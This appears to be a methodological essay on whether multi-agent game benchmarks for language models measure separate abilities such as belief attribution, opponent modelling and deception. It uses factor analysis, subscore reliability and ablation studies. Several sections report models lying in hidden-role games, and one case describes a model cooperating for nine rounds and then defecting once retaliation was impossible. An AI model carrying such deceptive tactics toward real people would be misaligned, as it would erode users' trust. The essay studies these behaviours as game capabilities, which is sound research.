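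Most games make more than one demand on players, so some designers give each game several labels. In 2024, *LLMArena* labelled poker, bargaining, an auction and Undercover, a party game in which one player has a slightly different word from everyone else, as tests of opponent modelling. It concluded, partly from low scores in the auction and in Hanabi, that models were weak at opponent modelling and team collaboration.

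The results for the other games don't support the claim about opponent modelling. On a scale where GPT-4 scores 100, the models averaged 61 in the auction but 89 in poker, 90 in bargaining and 78 in Undercover, compared with 79 across all games. The auction also requires arithmetic, which could explain the low score just as well. Undercover is also labelled "team collaboration", although the tested model always played alone against four copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo.

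Guertler and colleagues attach up to five weighted skills to each game in TextArena. If a game with rating R_g has weight w_g for a skill, the model's score for that skill is

Skill score = Σ (w_g × R_g) / Σ w_g.

If two skills have the same weights in every game, each model will get the same score for both, even if the skills differ. Some of the labels are also doubtful. For example, a single-player version of Guess Who has a theory-of-mind label, although the player only has to identify a hidden character by asking yes-or-no questions.

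*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, November 2026) is a more careful version of this approach. Fifteen AI researchers who specialise in games or play them keenly rated ten Game Arena games from 0 to 5 on six demands, which include "uncertainty and belief" and "social and mental-state" reasoning but not deception. Each game received between 3 and 15 ratings, and agreement was about 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper combines the ratings with results from 147,015 games between 39 models.

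Suppose a model's expected win rate is 20 points above even in poker and 10 points below even in chess. If the experts rate poker 5 and chess 1 for belief reasoning, the model's weighted average for belief reasoning is (5 × 20 − 1 × 10)/6 = +15 points. If they rate poker 2 and chess 5 for planning, its average for planning is about −1 point. The published profiles rescale the scores for each demand so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0. A model that scores 1 is therefore the best of those tested, but it may still perform poorly on that demand.

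These profiles can show differences that are not visible in the overall rating. In an earlier release with 23 models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating (247.0 and 243.3). Opus 5 did better on planning, tactics and spatial reasoning, while Sol did better on belief, social reasoning and language, and won 118 of their 200 poker matches.

But Opus 5 also produced 1.7 to 2.9 times as much reasoning text per turn in the board games it dominated, and Sol produced just over twice as much in poker and bargaining. Their profiles may therefore partly reflect how much each model reasoned in each game. Poker and bargaining also weigh heavily in both the belief and the social scores, so a model that excels at these two games will tend to do well on both. And since one demand combines uncertainty with belief, a model can raise its score on that demand by calculating poker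 odds better, without considering its opponent's beliefs.

### Separate metrics within shared games

A metric can measure a particular step in a game instead of the final result. In *MAgIC*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2023) calculate seven metrics from five games. The tested model always plays against GPT-4. Two of the games are Undercover and Chameleon. In Chameleon, all players but one know a secret word, and the one who doesn't know it tries to blend in.

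Their "judgement" score is the share of correct votes the model casts when it doesn't have the hidden role. The "reasoning" score comes from asking each player what roles the others have and what the others have deduced. Answering the second question is close to belief attribution, and the researchers check the answers against what the other players actually deduced.

Models with very different judgement scores can have similar reasoning scores. OpenAI's o1 voted correctly 90% of the time and Llama-2-70B only 45%, but their reasoning scores were 34.8% and 37.0%. If both metrics are accurate, o1 chose the right suspect far more often but was no better at describing what the other players thought, and a win rate could not have shown this.

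The "deception" score is less specific. It adds the model's win rate in the hidden role to a quarter of the share of secret-word guesses that were wrong, so a model can score high because the other players reason poorly. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored highest, at 77.5%, ahead of GPT-4 at 75.0% and o1 at 65.0%. Each of the two games had only 20 set-ups, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

The "Rationality" metric measures how often a model betrays the others in the prisoner's dilemma or contributes least to a common fund, whether or not that is the best reply to the other players. A model that always did both would get the highest possible score, even if its partners punished it so severely that it earned less than a cooperative player. With an added reasoning aid, GPT-4 won the prisoner's dilemma more often than GPT-3.5-Turbo but earned fewer points.

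To validate the metrics, Xu and colleagues plotted the seven scores on a radar chart and found that models with larger areas won more often. This is weak evidence that the metrics measure what their names suggest, because the deception score consists mostly of wins. The area also exaggerates the differences between models, since doubling every score quadruples it. The researchers report a more than threefold gap between o1 and Llama-2-70B, but o1's average score of 69 is only about twice Llama's 33.

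The word sets for Chameleon and Undercover were chosen after 200 trial games among copies of GPT-4, to give both sides a fairer chance of winning. The sets might still favour one side when other models play, but choosing them this way reduces the kind of role imbalance that MindGames left in Secret Mafia.

### Labels applied to transcripts

*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scores actions, stated reasoning and messages separately in 24 games, from a single prisoner's dilemma to Werewolf and a simple form of poker. Fixed rules convert the actions into statistics such as the cooperation rate. Claude Opus 4.5 then reads the players' explanations of their decisions and rates them for features such as opponent modelling and intention to deceive. It also sorts each message into one of 15 categories, such as a promise, a threat or a misleading statement.

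In one ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and defected in the last, when GPT-5.1 could no longer retaliate. Kimi-K2-Thinking's cooperation rate over the first nine rounds would have made it look reliable, but the score for self-interest in its explanations rose from an average of 34 out of 100 in the first three rounds to 63 in the next six and 94 in the last. Its messages stayed friendly, but its commitments became weaker.

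Eleven models and 50 people took part in the main experiment. The table gives some average scores for the hardest group of games, which involve hidden information and deception:

| Player | Actions | Stated reasoning | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |
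| People | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that models designed to reason at length "overthink" and "undercommunicate". The gap between reasoning and messages is large, but a low message score in these games isn't always a weakness, because the judge rates messages for clarity, credibility, persuasiveness and consistency with the player's actions. A werewolf who lies skilfully should lose points for consistency, and a poker player may have good reason to say nothing useful.

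The researchers also report that people's actions, reasoning and messages agree more closely than the models' do, especially in the hardest games. The averages in the table don't clearly support this. The three scores differ by up to 7 points for people, but by less than 3 for GPT-5.1 and for Claude Opus 4.5. People may still be more consistent within individual games, which averages may not show.

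Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its decision. A model that considers its opponent carefully but explains its move in one line could score low for opponent modelling, while one that writes a plausible analysis afterwards could score high. The judge's ratings agreed strongly with those of three experts on 200 games, and the researchers found no sign that the judge favoured longer explanations or models from its own company. These checks support the labels as descriptions of the text, but they can't show whether the text reflects how the model made its decision.

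The main results also don't give a separate score for each of the four demands. The judge rates opponent modelling and intention to deceive, but the results table combines these ratings with those for other features into one reasoning score. A rating for intention to deceive doesn't show whether the deception succeeded.

### What can be attributed to a single demand

The three designs support different conclusions about a low score:

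| Design | What a low score can locate | What it still mixes together |
|---|---|---|
| A game for each demand | A game in which the agent does badly | Every skill the game requires, rule-following and other players' errors |
| A metric for each demand | A step such as voting or predicting others' deductions | The named ability and anything else that affects that step |
| Labels on transcripts | The point at which a plan or message went wrong | The ability, the willingness to explain it and the judge's interpretation |

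A game chosen to test one demand doesn't isolate that demand, because an agent can win by other means. Colonel Blotto is supposed to test opponent modelling, but STARS improved its results by 22% with code that calculates legal divisions of troops. RLGaming trained one agent partly on examples of equilibrium play, a random mix of moves that no opponent can exploit and that requires no information about the opponent. The prisoner's dilemma is supposed to test trust, but RLGaming told its GPT-5 agent to build trust by cooperating early and then defect, so the agent's rating in that game depends partly on deception.

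The score also depends on the whole agent, including its instructions and any added code. In one team's tests, GPT-5-mini won 15% of its Secret Mafia games with minimal instructions and 70% when one copy assessed the situation and another chose the action. Because the model was the same, neither figure alone measures its capacity for deception or deduction.

A better way to isolate a demand is to change only the information it requires. In Colonel Blotto, researchers could have an agent play the same opponents with and without a record of their earlier moves. If it won 70% of its matches with the record and 50% without it, the difference would measure how much it gained from learning about the opponent. An agent playing an equilibrium strategy would show no difference, even if it had a high overall rating. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues gave models accurate beliefs about the other side in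 negotiation experiments to see whether poor inference was holding them back.

Transcript labels could then help explain the difference, for example by showing whether the agent noticed the opponent's pattern. The public MindGames data would only partly allow this, because the logs contain the agents' messages and moves but not their private reasoning.

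## Do the separate scores measure separate abilities?

Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others, so the four subscores may be noisy measurements of one general ability. If a model scores 70 for belief attribution and 62 for deception, its developers may conclude that it is worse at deception when the difference is only noise. Better test design does not remove the problem, because deception scores could still rise and fall with general ability.

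### How much one factor explains

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability was responsible. Researchers look for such an ability with factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables, or factors, that could explain the correlations between test scores.

The usual summary is the share of variance that the largest factor explains. This can sound more impressive than it is. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, the weighted average that captures the most variation explains a share of

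(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K.

If four tests all correlate with each other at 0.6, the first principal component explains 70% of the variance in their standardised scores. But any two of those tests can still rank many models differently.

Studies of language models have mostly found shares of about this size or larger. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, attributed 65.6% of the variance in 12 tests to a general factor, but needed a weaker second factor to fit the data. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a figure of almost 70%.

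Other results are more consistent with separate abilities. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, which explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* keeps five factors after discarding those no larger than random data would produce. These counts don't contradict the findings that one factor explains a large share of the variance, because a dominant factor can exist alongside several smaller ones.

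The choice of models also affects the result. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component explained 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks. But the models ranged from Llama 2, released in 2023, to much stronger ones from late 2024 or later, and newer models tend to be better at everything. Shoe size and vocabulary would be closely correlated in a school with pupils of all ages for a similar reason. When Krakauer compared models from the same period on four benchmarks, one component explained 92% of the variance for models from 2023 to early 2024, but 64% for those released from September 2024. The later group has only four models, so the fall may not be real.

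The best evidence that benchmark scores reflect more than general ability comes from *AI Cartography*, in which Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed over 4,000 AI models on six benchmarks. They preferred a factor model with one general factor and a smaller factor for each benchmark. AI models tuned to follow instructions scored higher on the instruction-following factor but tended to score lower on the "soft reasoning" factor, which a single ability can't explain. However, some of the more flexible factor models still fitted well after the researchers had randomly shuffled the questions among the benchmarks, so the benchmarks' names are only a rough guide to which questions belong together.

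These studies provide little evidence about the four demands. Hardy and colleagues used benchmarks that cover instruction following, mathematics, knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, and Krakauer's five main benchmarks cover mathematics, code, science and general knowledge. Neither set includes a dedicated test of social reasoning.

A large general factor also doesn't prove that there is a single general ability. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical pattern from the claim that one mental capacity causes it. A larger model trained on more text may get better at bluffing and at arithmetic without using the same mechanism for both. The two scores would then rise together in most comparisons, but a developer could still improve one without the other.

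### The general factor in social games

A study by He and colleagues provides more direct evidence because it tested ten models on both 22 social games and outside benchmarks. Ratings in the six hidden-role games had rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.87 with the theory-of-mind benchmarks ToMBench and FANToM. They also had correlations of 0.81 and 0.76 with MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which test general knowledge and reasoning. With only ten models, these differences are too small to show that hidden-role games measure theory of mind rather than general ability.

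The researchers also calculated a rating for each skill from the games they had tagged with it, much as TextArena does. The theory-of-mind and deception ratings have a correlation of about 0.99, but they rest largely on the same results, so the correlation is weaker evidence for a single ability than it looks. Ten games are tagged with deception and 11 with theory of mind, and eight games have both tags.

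The models ranked very differently in other games. Ratings in the two economic games, one about bargaining and one about trading cards, had a correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, came last overall but first in three games.

The way Qwen3-1.7B won suggests that low correlations like these may not be evidence of separate abilities, because playing one part of a game badly can make another part easier. In Insider, players ask yes-or-no questions to find a secret word that one of them, the Insider, already knows. If they find it, they then try to identify the Insider. Qwen3-1.7B's questions were so poor that the Insider usually had to give the word away, which made it easy to spot. Its players caught the Insider in 76% of the games in which someone found the word. GPT-5-mini's players asked better questions and often found the word together, so a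 correct guess didn't reveal who the Insider was, and they caught the Insider in only 26%.

Something similar happened in Sheriff of Nottingham, in which one player decides whether to inspect the others' bags for contraband or accept a bribe. Bags offered with a bribe contained contraband 85% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84% of them, while GPT-4o inspected 29% and accepted the bribe for the rest. Inspecting nearly every bag is a good policy in this game, but it doesn't require an unusual ability to detect lies.

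A rating can also depend on the goal a model plays for. In the bargaining game, GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half of the tokens, and GPT-4o rejected 78% of them. Accepting earns more tokens, but rejecting keeps the opponent from getting further ahead, and the player with more tokens wins. GPT-4o won 76% of its games and GPT-5-mini 56%. This difference in win rate may come from playing for a lead instead of for total tokens, rather than from better reasoning about the opponent.

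### When a subscore is worth reporting

In 2008, the statistician Shelby Haberman proposed a test of whether a subscore adds anything to the total. Under this test, a subscore is worth reporting only if it predicts the true subscore better than the total does. The true subscore is the average a model would get if researchers could test it endlessly.

A subscore's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between models rather than chance. If the reliability is 0.6, the subscore explains 60% of the variance in the true ability. The total score may explain more of that variance because it is based on more data.

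Suppose a benchmark has two equally variable subscores, each with reliability R, and the true abilities have a correlation of ρ. The share of the variance in one true ability that the total explains is

R × (1 + ρ)² / (2 × (1 + R × ρ)).

With a reliability of 0.6, the results are:

| Correlation between the true abilities | Explained by the ability's own subscore | Explained by the total |
|---|---|---|
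| 0.95 | 60% | 73% |
| 0.68 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.50 | 60% | 52% |

If the two abilities correlate at 0.95, the total estimates each one better than its own subscore does, because averaging two measurements of nearly the same thing cancels some of the noise. A developer who wanted to know how well the model deceives would do better to use the total than the deception score. If they correlate at 0.5, the subscore is more informative, because the total mixes in too much of the other ability.

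A weighted combination can explain more of the variance than either the ability's own subscore or the simple total. At a true correlation of 0.5, the best combination gives most of the weight to the ability's own subscore and explains about 63% of the variance. At 0.95, it explains 73%, no more than the simple total does.

Playing more games also makes a subscore more reliable. At a reliability of 0.6, the subscore is worth reporting only if the true correlation is below about 0.68. At a reliability of 0.9, that limit rises to about 0.90, but getting there takes about six times as much data. A subscore that adds nothing in a small benchmark may therefore be useful in a larger one, even with the same models and abilities.

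He and colleagues report enough for a rough version of this comparison. They split their data into random halves and checked how well the two halves agreed. This reliability was only 0.55 for the social-strategy games, in which players form alliances and vote one another out. Yet ratings in those games correlated at 0.88 with ratings in the hidden-role games, which is about as high as such noisy ratings allow. A model's hidden-role ranking is therefore probably a better guide to its true strength in the social-strategy games than its ranking in those games.

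The economic games' rating, by contrast, is worth reporting separately, because its reliability was 0.68 and the overall ranking predicts almost nothing about it. But Haberman's test shows only that a subscore contains stable information missing from the total. That information might reflect negotiating skill, a habit of accepting poor offers, or a quirk of the card-trading rules.

### Measuring each demand in several games

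Researchers can investigate what a subscore measures with the multitrait-multimethod design, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. They measure several abilities ("traits") with several kinds of test ("methods") and compare the correlations between the scores. For a multi-agent benchmark, the traits would be belief attribution, opponent modelling, deception and cooperative inference, and the methods would be different games.

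Suppose researchers score deception and belief attribution in both Werewolf and Among Us. These invented correlations show what they might find:

| Scores compared | If the demands are separate | If the scores mostly reflect the game | If there is one general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in both games | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Deception and belief attribution, both in Werewolf | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
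| Deception in Werewolf and belief attribution in Among Us | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In the first and last columns, the deception scores agree equally well across games, so that agreement alone can't show that deception is a separate ability. The deception scores must also agree more with each other than with the belief attribution scores.

He and colleagues do not run the full design, but their data allow part of it. For six hidden-role games, they report how often a model on the majority side detected hidden opponents, measured by its votes against them or, in Resistance, where players don't vote against individuals, by how often it proposed a team without a spy. Models' detection rates in Werewolves have a rank correlation of 0.99 with their rates in Undercover, 0.82 with Chameleon, 0.63 with Resistance, 0.62 with Spyfall and −0.06 with Insider. Except in Insider, models that find werewolves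 also tend to find other hidden opponents.

But voting accuracy in Werewolves also has a rank correlation of 0.99 with the overall rating across 18 competitive games. It correlates as strongly with that rating as with the most similar detection score, which is the pattern in the last column of the table.

In a further Werewolves experiment, He and colleagues removed the discussion, so the Seer could no longer tell the others what its inspections had revealed. The other villagers' accuracy fell from 53% to 40%, about the same as random voting. Much of a good detection score may therefore come from using an honest player's report rather than from spotting a liar.

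The results for keeping secrets are more promising. In Chameleon, the players who know the secret word must hint at it without giving it away. Models that kept the word out of their clues also tended to do well on FANToM (a correlation of 0.85), and a similar measure from Spyfall had a correlation of 0.91. The correlations with the two general benchmarks were only 0.34 to 0.51. Researchers would expect this pattern if keeping a secret depends on tracking who knows what.

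With ten models, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.47 to 0.96, and one of 0.51 has an interval of about −0.18 to 0.86. The measure also depends on which part of the game it covers. GPT-4o players never gave away the secret word in their clues, but they named it in the discussion in 96% of their games. This may not show a failure to track beliefs, because the prompt did not warn them that the Chameleon could read their messages.

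Outside social games, Haznitrama and colleagues compared three tests adapted from neuropsychology with external benchmarks of the same abilities. An image test of abstract reasoning had a correlation of 0.87 with a similar benchmark, ARC-AGI 2, and only 0.09 with the average of 11 general benchmarks. This is the pattern expected if the test measures a separate ability, but it comes from six models. The other two tests, of spatial updating and cognitive flexibility, had correlations of 0.43 and 0.24 with their matching benchmarks, and neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

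### Whether improvement carries over

Another approach is to improve a model's play in one game and see what else changes. He et al. had GPT-5-mini play ten games against itself, write a strategy guide from the records, and read the guide before further games.

A guide based on Werewolves raised the werewolves' win rate from 37% to 67% and the villagers' from 63% to 72%. Guides based on Spyfall and Resistance made little difference in those games. When the model used a guide based only on the other games, the hidden side gained 39 Elo points on average and the majority side lost 64, but both 95% intervals included zero (−35 to 109 and −145 to 10).

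If lying in these games depended on one skill that advice could improve, lessons from two of them should have helped in the third. The results therefore give some reason to think that success at lying depends on the game. But a guide changes a model's tactics rather than its underlying ability, and good tactics for a werewolf may be bad ones for a spy. For example, GPT-5-mini wrote another guide using only the rules of Resistance, with an instruction for spies to fail every mission they joined together. Following it exposed both spies, and they won one game out of 60.

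Training models would test this better than giving them advice. Researchers could train one copy of a model to identify what other players believe and another to lie convincingly, then test both on all four abilities in games they had not practised. If each copy improved only on the ability it was trained in, the abilities would be at least partly separate. If both improved on all four, the separate scores would be much harder to justify.

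### Uneven profiles and expert labels

Uneven results, such as 90% on one kind of question and 20% on another, may only mean that one test is harder, although designers sometimes cite them to support separate scores. Every pupil in a class might do better in spelling than in algebra, even if the same pupils came top in both.

In Tong and colleagues' benchmark, models answered about 95% of the questions correctly in one test of reasoning about desires and about 60% in another. Both tests belong to the same category, so the gap can't be evidence that the categories measure separate abilities. To show that two categories do, researchers need to find that some models are relatively strong in the first and others in the second, by more than chance would produce.

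*NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides social intelligence into 11 dimensions and 34 narrower facets. Sixteen experts rated the parts of an early version for necessity, relevance and distinctness, and agreed closely. Their agreement is limited evidence that the parts measure separate abilities, because two questions can look different to an expert and still depend on the same ability in a model.

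Qi and colleagues tested five models on 137 questions, about four for each facet. With only five models, the correlation between two dimensions has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The test may still help a developer find particular mistakes, but it can't show that there are 11 separate abilities.

### Why theory-of-mind tests disagree in people

Psychologists face the same question about theory-of-mind tests for people. Katherine Warnell and Elizabeth Redcay reported in 2019 that different tests were only weakly correlated in both children and adults. This could be because theory of mind is a collection of separate abilities, or because the tests are too unreliable to show a connection.

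Unreliable tests make correlations look smaller than they are. On average,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

An observed correlation of 0.2 between two tests can mean that they measure mostly different things or mostly the same thing, depending on how reliable the tests are. The true correlation is 0.25 if each test has a reliability of 0.8, but 0.8 if each has a reliability of 0.25.

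Most adults get nearly every answer right on an easy theory-of-mind test, so their few mistakes may reflect inattention more than differences in ability. The classic false-belief tasks now have the same problem with language models.

The formula applies to multi-agent benchmarks too. Two subscores, each with a reliability of 0.6, would have an observed correlation of only 0.57 even if their true correlation were 0.95. A designer might mistake that low figure for evidence that the subscores measure different abilities, when they measure nearly the same one.

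With language models, researchers can largely overcome this problem. A person gets tired of a test or remembers it, but a fresh copy of a model can play thousands of games under the same conditions. However, researchers have few distinct models to compare. Correlations between abilities depend on the number of models compared, and many models share training data or descend from one another.

Even a clear result in people would not show whether these abilities are separate in language models. People are built much alike, while a benchmark may compare models of very different sizes, which makes a general factor more likely. Models also learn differently, so abilities that are separate in people could share a mechanism in a model, or the reverse.

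### Evidence from inside models

Researchers can look for shared mechanisms directly by disabling parts of a model. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) does this for theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. These correspond roughly to belief attribution and cooperative inference, although the paper tested them with multiple-choice questions rather than games.

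In a comparison of 48 models, theory-of-mind scores and pragmatic scores had a correlation of 0.68. A model's theory-of-mind score also predicted its pragmatic score better than its results on two general language tests did. This suggests that the two scores have something in common besides basic language skill, but it could still be general reasoning.

Next, they looked for the internal units most involved in theory of mind by comparing each unit's activity on questions about minds with its activity on similar questions that don't involve minds. In one story, Mia moves Tom's keys while he is out, and the model has to say where Tom will look. In a comparison story, a printed bus timetable is out of date, and the model has to say what the timetable shows. Both stories involve outdated information, but only the first involves a false belief.

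The researchers then set the units selected for theory of mind, at most 1% of the total, to zero in 20 models. Accuracy fell on both theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning. For a model that had answered 60% of the questions correctly, the estimated fall is about 6 percentage points on theory of mind and 7 on pragmatic reasoning. If the two abilities used entirely separate mechanisms, disabling these units should not have affected pragmatic reasoning in particular.

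Tsvilodub and colleagues call this suggestive evidence for shared mechanisms, and their caution is justified. Disabling the same number of the least responsive units caused most of the same damage. Disabling the theory-of-mind units caused a reliably larger loss, but only by 1 or 2 percentage points in the same example. It also didn't clearly harm pragmatic reasoning more than general language ability. In some of the models, it also made it harder to keep track of objects in a story, so the shared mechanism may be for tracking information rather than representing minds.

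Disabling one set of units did no more harm than disabling the least responsive units. This is puzzling because the researchers had chosen that set using stories about what speakers mean, so it should have been the most relevant to pragmatic reasoning.

Some closely related tendencies seem to be separate. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) found that three small models' theory-of-mind skill was separate from their tendency to claim to have minds.

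Evidence about a model's internal mechanisms also isn't enough to show whether separate scores are useful, because two abilities can share a mechanism and still differ enough for a developer to need both scores. Similarly, a triathlete needs separate times for cycling and swimming, even though both depend on the heart and lungs.

### Demands that depend on one another

The four scores will unavoidably correlate to some extent because the abilities overlap. To deceive someone deliberately, an agent usually has to consider what they already believe and what would change their mind. For example, an impostor that claims to have been in Medbay will fail if it has forgotten that a listener was alone there at the time.

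Suppose a lie succeeds only if the liar judges the listener's beliefs correctly and then delivers the lie convincingly. If a model does the first 80% of the time and the second 50% of the time, and the two are independent, it succeeds 40% of the time. Now suppose that models are spread evenly from 0 to 100% on both skills, and that the two skills are unrelated across models. Belief attribution and successful deception will still correlate at about 0.65.

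A high correlation between those two scores may therefore arise because one skill is part of the other, so it does not prove that there is a general ability. A correlation of 0.65 is also just below the break-even point of 0.68 in the Haberman example, so a deception subscore with a reliability of 0.6 would be barely worth reporting.

If deception depends on belief attribution, few models should lie well but misjudge beliefs, while some should do the reverse. If many models lied well but misjudged beliefs, there would be two possible explanations. Their lies might work without any thought about the listener, as when an impostor fools a careless crew by always claiming to have been in the same quiet room, regardless of what anyone has seen. Alternatively, the belief test might not measure an ability that the models use in play.

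The other demands overlap similarly. Choosing a helpful hint requires some idea of what the partner knows, but Rocca and colleagues found that models could describe this knowledge correctly and still choose the wrong word. Predicting an opponent may require belief attribution if the opponent acts on a false belief, but not if it plays rock 60% of the time whatever happens. The correlation between opponent modelling and belief attribution scores will therefore depend on which opponents the designer includes.

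Telling a model what others believe, as Zhang and colleagues did in negotiation, could also separate belief attribution from the other things deception requires. If an impostor in Among Us lies no better after learning whom each crewmate suspects, it either can't or won't use that information to lie convincingly.
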